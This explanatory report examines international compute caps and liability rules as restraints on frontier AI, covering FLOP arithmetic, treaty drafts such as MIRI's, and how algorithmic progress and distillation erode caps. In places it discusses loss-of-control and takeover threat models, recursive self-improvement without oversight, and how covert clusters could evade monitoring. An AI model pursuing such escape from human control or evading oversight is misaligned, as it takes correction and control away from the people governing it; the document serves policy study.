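# International compute agreements and liability rules as restraints on frontier AI development

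## What are a compute accord and a liability regime, and why might they restrain AI?

A compute accord is an agreement between states to limit or supervise the computing power used to train AI models, or the specialised chips that supply it. A liability regime is the set of legal rules that determine who pays when a product or activity hurts someone. For AI, these rules mostly determine when the company that built a system must compensate people the system harmed. Both could restrain frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train models at or near the highest current capability. States have never concluded a compute accord, but every developer already operates under some liability law, even if its reach is uncertain.

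People who want more restraint worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about systems that their makers can no longer control. Opponents worry that restraint would delay medical cures and economic growth, and hand the lead to a rival state. Many people have both worries, including Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also called on developers to slow down.

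### Training compute and how to estimate it

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

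A short formula gives a good estimate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, derive it in two steps. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token, and the whole training run costs

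C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. For that model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes the extra work long texts require.

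The hardware method estimates the same quantity by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. Training runs typically reach between 20% and 60% of peak. At 40%, a cluster of that size performs about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and needs roughly 64 days to do the 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the example. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it requires no knowledge of the model's design. The company that rents out the data centre could do most of the calculation.

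Both methods require first deciding which operations count. DeepMind, for example, trained its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017 by having it play against itself. Producing each move of practice play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the work. Erben and colleagues would count the practice play, since the moves had little value for training any other program. They would leave out text that one model writes and another later trains on, because developers can reuse it. But a recital of the EU's AI Act lists generating such synthetic data among the activities that should count. A legal text that uses a figure like 10^26 FLOP therefore needs to specify which operations count toward it.

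### Why policy turned to chips

Regulators care about training compute because, over many generations of models, more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, though they are observed trends that nobody has derived from theory. More capable models can do more damage when misused, since many abilities have both good and bad uses. For example, a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. Developers can also estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but they can't estimate the finished model's abilities in advance.

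The European Union's legislators and the White House therefore adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule prohibited any training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which predates the European study of the same title and shares one author with it, defended such thresholds only as an initial filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures. That caution was sensible, because any fixed threshold becomes less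 useful as algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, lets models reach the same capability with less training compute.

The other reason for the interest in compute is practical. Girish Sastry and colleagues described it in 2024 as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) uses in its review of treaty proposals. Large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can find the buildings. People can count the chips, and a seller or a government can keep them from a particular buyer, as the United States has tried to do with China through export controls since 2022.

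*Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, shows how well outsiders can count AI chips. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help, in the third quarter of 2026. They estimated that the shipment had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI has no powers of inspection, but it produced that figure within weeks of the quarter's end. However, the estimate covers total shipments and gives little information about where each chip went or what anyone is running on it.

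The supply chain behind the chips is narrow. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, followed by AMD, Google and a few others. Most of these firms own no chip factories and rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their most advanced designs. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print circuit patterns onto silicon. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply of advanced chips if they acted together.

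China is building its own supply chain, with chips from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that the Chinese alternative is real and, for now, smaller.

Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute. Someone can copy a dataset onto a drive, and an engineer who knows an improved method can take it to another country. Heim and Koessler add that model designs and training algorithms are hard to quantify, and that there is no standard way to measure the quantity and quality of data together. Even parameter counts are hard to obtain, because developers treat them as trade secrets.

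Cost narrows the field further, since few organisations can pay for a frontier training run. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together use probably less than half of the world's AI compute. An accord that supervised only those five would probably leave out most of the hardware, so its drafters would also have to consider cloud companies and other large owners.

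### Acting before harm and acting after it

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If its government has joined an accord with a compute cap (a threshold above which training is prohibited) of 10^26 FLOP, the run becomes a violation once it passes that threshold, whether or not the model would have hurt anyone. An inspector only has to establish how many operations the run used.

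Under a liability regime alone, the same run is lawful. The developer can train the model and sell access to it, and courts have nothing to decide until someone is harmed. The injured person must then identify the system responsible, show that it caused the injury, meet the applicable legal standard and collect the money. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it caused regardless of how careful it was.

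Liability has some effect before any harm occurs, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Insurers strengthen this effect when they charge careless clients more or refuse to cover them. But liability requires payment only after an injury, whereas an accord restricts the activity itself. A compute cap will therefore forbid some harmless projects and permit some dangerous ones that fall below it. A liability rule avoids the need for a fixed limit by leaving the decision to the developer, who knows the system best. But it works only if there is a victim who can sue, a court with power over the defendant and a defendant with enough money to pay. A catastrophe, which is what many supporters of restraint are most concerned about, could remove all three.

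An accord and a liability regime also involve different parties. An accord binds governments, which must then bind the companies on their territory through domestic law, and it can in principle cover a government's own military laboratories. Under a liability regime, an injured person usually sues a company, and victims can rarely sue a foreign state for what its laboratories built. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to purely national rules: the chip supply chain crosses borders, so compliance checks must too; the harms also cross borders; and a state that restrains only its own developers may fall behind one that does not. The third reason also applies to liability, because a country that makes its developers pay in full for accidents raises their costs relative to those of foreign competitors.

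### Stopping, slowing and taking care

Debates about restraint often conflate three aims: stopping development above some level, slowing it, and making it more careful. The same compute threshold can serve any of them. A treaty might ban every training run above 10^26 FLOP until states agree otherwise, which would stop development through larger runs. It might set the cap at 10^26 this year and raise it on a schedule, which would slow development. Or it might require an outside audit of every run above 10^26, which would cause no delay if the developer passed quickly. Scholefield and colleagues propose something close to the audit version, but their international network of government AI safety institutes could also order a pause if the audits revealed unacceptable risk.

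In the debate of 2026, deliberately slowing AI development is called pacing. Its best-known advocate, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation to slow the frontier, but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing does not have to rely on limits on compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross an agreed level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The promise would combine slowing with care, because it would slow a laboratory only while its safety work lagged. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in basing a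 limit on loss but shares the proposal's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors) without human oversight.

Liability mainly encourages developers to take care. It doesn't forbid any development, so a developer that can afford to pay for its accidents may go as fast as it likes. It could slow development as a side effect, if expected damages made some projects unprofitable or if precautions took time.

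Distinguishing the aims matters because an objection to one may have little force against another. In September 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month he signed a pact with six AI companies that called for audits and outside evaluators.

That pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is not a compute accord, since its parties are a president and six firms. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. As of December 2026, no binding international cap on training compute exists. In Congress, Senate negotiators have discussed requiring developers to design against catastrophic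 risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Some plaintiffs are already suing OpenAI under existing law.

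## What would an international limit on training compute prohibit?

The only detailed accounts of a compute cap are drafts, most of them by researchers and campaigners. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of these thresholds would trigger a ban, while others would only subject the developer to regulation. The drafts also differ on whether anyone should be allowed to train above the cap.

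### The 2023 treaty and the exempt laboratory

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, built around a global compute cap. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety rules, for example on outside audits and information security. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, by armed forces as well as companies. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the higher threshold. A future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

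The ban on possession and use has become less practical. Llama 3.1 405B took about forty times 10^24 FLOP to train, and Meta let anyone download it. The treaty would put everyone who has a copy in violation.

The treaty text exempts nobody, but in a companion policy paper Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation has a similar body, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, for models above 10^23 FLOP. Bilge's treaty also limits the laboratory itself to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

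Supporters of exempting an international consortium from the limit argue that a single project would have no rival to race against and could study how to control powerful systems. It might also attract the technical staff that an oversight body needs. Critics reply that if the threshold is low enough to cross safely, governments will want to cross it for their own projects and will resent the consortium's monopoly. If the threshold instead marks the point beyond which nobody knows how to control a system, they argue, the consortium doesn't know either, and its international membership doesn't make the training run any safer.

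The dilemma is persuasive about loss of control but omits theft and misuse. A model that is dangerous mainly because criminals might steal it would be safer in one well-guarded laboratory, but Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject a joint project for now, arguing that no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI with human values either. But they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their ban, so part of this dispute is about timing.

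One variant would exempt a single alliance from the limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out frontier training runs, while states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This would be easier to set up than a global laboratory, but a government outside the alliance would have to accept limits on its own developers while its rivals continued frontier training.

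### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the most detailed of these drafts in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because it would be nearly impossible to prove that a laboratory intended to build such a system, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is presumed to be an attempt to do so.

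The limits themselves are:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, with its code and data. It needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site, and it may use only training techniques from an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training on large datasets, is illegal above 10^23 FLOP. All further training of models that predate the agreement falls under this rule.

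The draft partly settles which operations count. It counts every operation in full, including those on the shorter, less precise numbers that chips process faster, so a developer couldn't claim that these should count for less. Its definition of a training run also includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and self-play like AlphaGo Zero's. It doesn't mention text that one model generates for another to learn from, and it leaves open whether several post-training runs on the same model add up. A developer could try ten such runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, although inspectors would have to approve all ten.

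Unlike the 2023 treaty, the agreement would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with far more compute than the limit. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. A technical body could also grant exceptions, including some above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions.

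The agreement would also require each state, within 120 days, to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and register it. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The most unusual article restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and building better AI chips. An international office would classify each activity as controlled, meaning monitored, or prohibited. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it because algorithmic progress would otherwise undermine the compute limit.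 Research on particular applications, such as diagnosis or materials science, would remain unrestricted. That boundary looks hard to draw, since a more efficient way to train a medical model will often work for a general one too.

### Why 10^24 FLOP, and why 16 chips

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the thresholds. The drafters used compute as a substitute for abilities because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. But they cannot calculate how much compute is dangerous. Scaling laws forecast how accurately a model will predict text, and using that to forecast whether it could, say, do AI research on its own is largely guesswork. The laws also assume fixed training methods and data, but both have been improving quickly.

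MIRI acknowledges that setting the limit at 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. It is betting that this much compute isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that later illicit research won't lower the requirement to 10^22 FLOP. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

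The drafters therefore put the ban below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1, built from V3, took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025. The drafters didn't consider these models dangerous in the sense that concerned them. They wanted a margin because they expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model. One year has now passed, so by their reasoning the limit may already need to be lowered.

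The other thresholds have more practical justifications. Many models above the line can be downloaded, so no government could stop people from running them, but a limit on post-training could stop anyone from improving them substantially. The 10^22 figure is high enough that hobbyists shouldn't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

The 16-chip limit follows from simple arithmetic. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17, so they reach the ban after

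10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second and need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, which is almost five years. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
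| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, rather than five. They assume that the chips use an 8-bit number format, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and reach 50% of that peak. These assumptions are optimistic but possible, so two years is the safer figure for anyone drafting a rule. Someone who stayed below the registration limit could therefore reach 10^22 FLOP in a week or two, but would need to run the chips continuously for years to reach 10^24.

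A large data centre with 100,000 H100s could train a prohibited model from scratch in less than a day, too quickly for anyone to notice the run and object. This is a good reason to require approval before training starts.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own a cluster that has to be registered, but many universities and small companies would. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small, and Scher and colleagues add that the registration threshold might still have to fall to eight H100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the ban would reach well beyond the few companies at the frontier.

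### Supervising large runs without banning them

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would require audits of models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise it, and decide how to count compute. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Unless they were convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The rules would ideally cover both military and civilian models.

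A limit that depends on safety tests would sacrifice much less than a ban if most large models turn out to be safe. But it relies heavily on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science. They cite the UK's AI institute, which has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues would add that a test can come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Testing during development reduces that problem only if the tests reveal dangerous abilities before they can do damage.

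*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, takes a third approach. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which both countries jointly regulate frontier development so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead.

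The plan allows much further development. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at models as capable as a human genius and work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They then deploy millions of these systems. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that AI research becomes transparent and that many companies and countries nearly catch up to the frontier. Scher and colleagues' agreement would instead cap training, possibly for decades, at a level that developers have already passed.

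The plan aims to track 98.5% of chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips as well as their share. If 1.5% of the TPUs that Epoch AI counted in a single quarter went untracked, they would be equivalent to 30,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in less than a day.

A limit that starts with data centres could spread to consumer goods. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as a risk. If output seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, the options under the plan would be to redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI, or to introduce a cap-and-trade scheme, in which a government fixes the total and lets buyers trade permits. Both would be much less intrusive than inspecting people's computers.

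In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project also suggests ways to slow AI within the United States that don't involve counting training operations, and it considers them promising for an international agreement too. The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers with existing models. A milder version would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish, leaving 5% for building stronger models. The publication requirement is meant to discourage cheating, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

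Another option would bar companies from doing AI research with any model less than about nine months old. The most ambitious option would limit risk directly, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. This comes closest to what people want to limit, but it is also the most subjective. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would lobby the assessors and that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Counting operations is crude, but it leaves less room for lobbying and political punishment.

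### Thresholds in domestic law

Existing compute thresholds are much less restrictive than any of these drafts. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP imposes duties on developers but does not cap training compute, and California's threshold of 10^26 works the same way. California's legislature used that figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in a law he signed in 2025. That law requires developers to report serious safety incidents and the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

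Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 goes further. Quartz reported that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish summaries, have at least one independent evaluator review the findings and protect their models from theft. The government could block or delay the deployment of a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue.

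The proposal contains no cap on training. One of the four risks it names is AI that speeds up AI development, but much of that work happens inside the company, and it isn't clear that a power to block release would cover it. The proposal's financial tests spare small companies from heavy paperwork, but an international cap could hardly include such tests, because a state laboratory may have no revenue and a well-funded newcomer could train a very large model before it earned anything.

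Training gpt-oss-120B took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a twentieth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would still make it illegal to train the same model again anywhere in the world.

### Objections to a ban

A ban would give up the good that stronger models could do. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead. They point out that people would keep today's models, that work on specialised systems could continue and that the technical body could make exceptions. How much of the benefit this would save depends on which kind of model it comes from. A system that only designs drugs might well get an exception, but a general model that reads the scientific literature and plans experiments wouldn't. Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases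 probably depends on general models.

Scher and colleagues' main reply is that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no government would tolerate such odds from any other technology. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower figure. Scher and colleagues also note that societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in nuclear power. This is true, though in most countries the precautions have been licences and inspections, which are closer to what Scholefield and colleagues propose.

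Some critics would accept a halt but want it to start later or be shorter. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that the spread of chips makes a later agreement harder to enforce. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be long enough, and their proposed agreement has no end date. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include several years of success in solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Some people will always dispute such a consensus, so the halt could continue after the danger has passed.

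The other serious objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. It would gather AI chips into monitored sites, give foreign officials access to training data and track researchers' jobs. An Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, would oversee it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of fifteen, ten of them elected, and required a two-thirds vote for exceptions. It also treated a monitored run as approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days. In the November version, a hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as more flexible and closer to the real balance of power. Their defense is plausible, but other states would have good reason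 to prefer the earlier text.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, with companies in charge of it. A government that thought superintelligence was decades away, or that planned to bring its laboratories under public control first, would gain much less from the same surveillance.

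## Does limiting training compute still limit what AI can do?

Every compute cap rests on the assumption that developers can't build much more capable models without more training compute. This is roughly true at any one moment, because a larger training run produces a better model if the methods and data stay the same. But methods keep improving, and more of a model's capability now comes from work that isn't counted in its own training compute. A fixed cap therefore restrains developers less each year.

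### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program, took 44 times less compute than in 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Efficiency has improved faster for language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a job that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

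A newer estimate is higher still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then fitted the line

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer content with last year's capability can therefore let ln(F) fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77, which means dividing F by e^1.77, or about six.

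If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years to fall a hundredfold, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP:

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time for 10^26 to become 10^24 | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 8.5 years | 5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate for language models | 4.2 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
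| 6-fold | 2025 estimate, leading models | 2.6 years | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 9-fold | 2025 estimate, most efficient models | 2.1 years | 7.3 × 10^26 |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP now takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, then in 2.6 years 1,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves it unrestricted below 10^22, also a hundredfold gap. Unless the draft's restrictions on research slowed this progress, within 2.6 years anyone could freely train models as capable as those that now require 10^24 FLOP.

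The sixfold figure is uncertain. The Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues report a full range from no gain to fiftyfold. Their estimate also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If much recent progress is of this kind, developers who had to stay below 10^24 would gain less than sixfold a year. They would also struggle to discover techniques that help only in runs above the cap. So a strict cap probably somewhat slows the algorithmic progress that would weaken it, though nobody has measured by how much.

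### What a count of one training run misses

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capability index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024. At roughly that time, the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

A rule that counts all training compute still covers reinforcement learning, but one that counted only pretraining, the first stage, would miss a large share of the compute. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. The developer of the model Beam pretrained it on 6,144 Nvidia chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of the same chips for another four. Pretraining made up at most 37% of the combined chip time.

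Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model acquires much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe, used for DeepSeek V4 among others, in which a developer trains several specialist models and distils them all into one. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer trains ten specialists with 8 × 10^23 each, then a final model with the same amount. Each run is legal, but together they use almost nine times the cap. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because much of such models' ability may come from compute used elsewhere. An accord that let people keep using today's strongest models would also leave those models available to distil from.

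Developers can also use more compute when a model is in use. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. An answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations, while an answer with 100,000 tokens of working takes 8 × 10^16, two hundred times as many. The longer answer often solves problems that the short one gets wrong, and none of its compute counts as training. However, the extra compute is needed again for every question, so a limit on the number of chips would still restrain this approach, even though a cap on training wouldn't.

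### Anthropic's figures and the case against compute accords

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run.

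Laws in California and New York use a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, so they can miss some of the strongest. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish defended Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold lower threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

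In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A, for instance, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute, a smaller hidden cluster could train one. Plan A's tracking could miss the equivalent of 30,000 H100s from a single quarter's TPUs, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 97 days. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than modelled in Plan A, so the pause couldn't last as long.

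Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" Claude models doesn't mean all of them. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that new methods have since tripled efficiency. If so, training it again would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan says outside estimates like these have run too high, but Nesov's point about the wording is fair.

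A better reply is that training runs are only one use of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. A state with a small hidden cluster might reproduce last year's model but still be unable to run the experiments needed to develop a better one. The disclosure therefore weakens a cap on individual runs more than it weakens an accord that limits the total stock of chips. But this defence works only if the experimental results stay secret, because a covert project that could read them, as Plan A would allow, wouldn't need to run the experiments itself.

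### Limiting loss instead of compute

If better algorithms keep eroding a limit on compute, one response is to limit something closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss. A tester takes text the model has not seen and averages

−ln(p)

over all its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% and a loss of 0.7 to about 50%. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity.) A developer who finds a more efficient algorithm reaches a given loss with less compute but still has to stop there, so this kind of limit doesn't need lowering every time methods improve.

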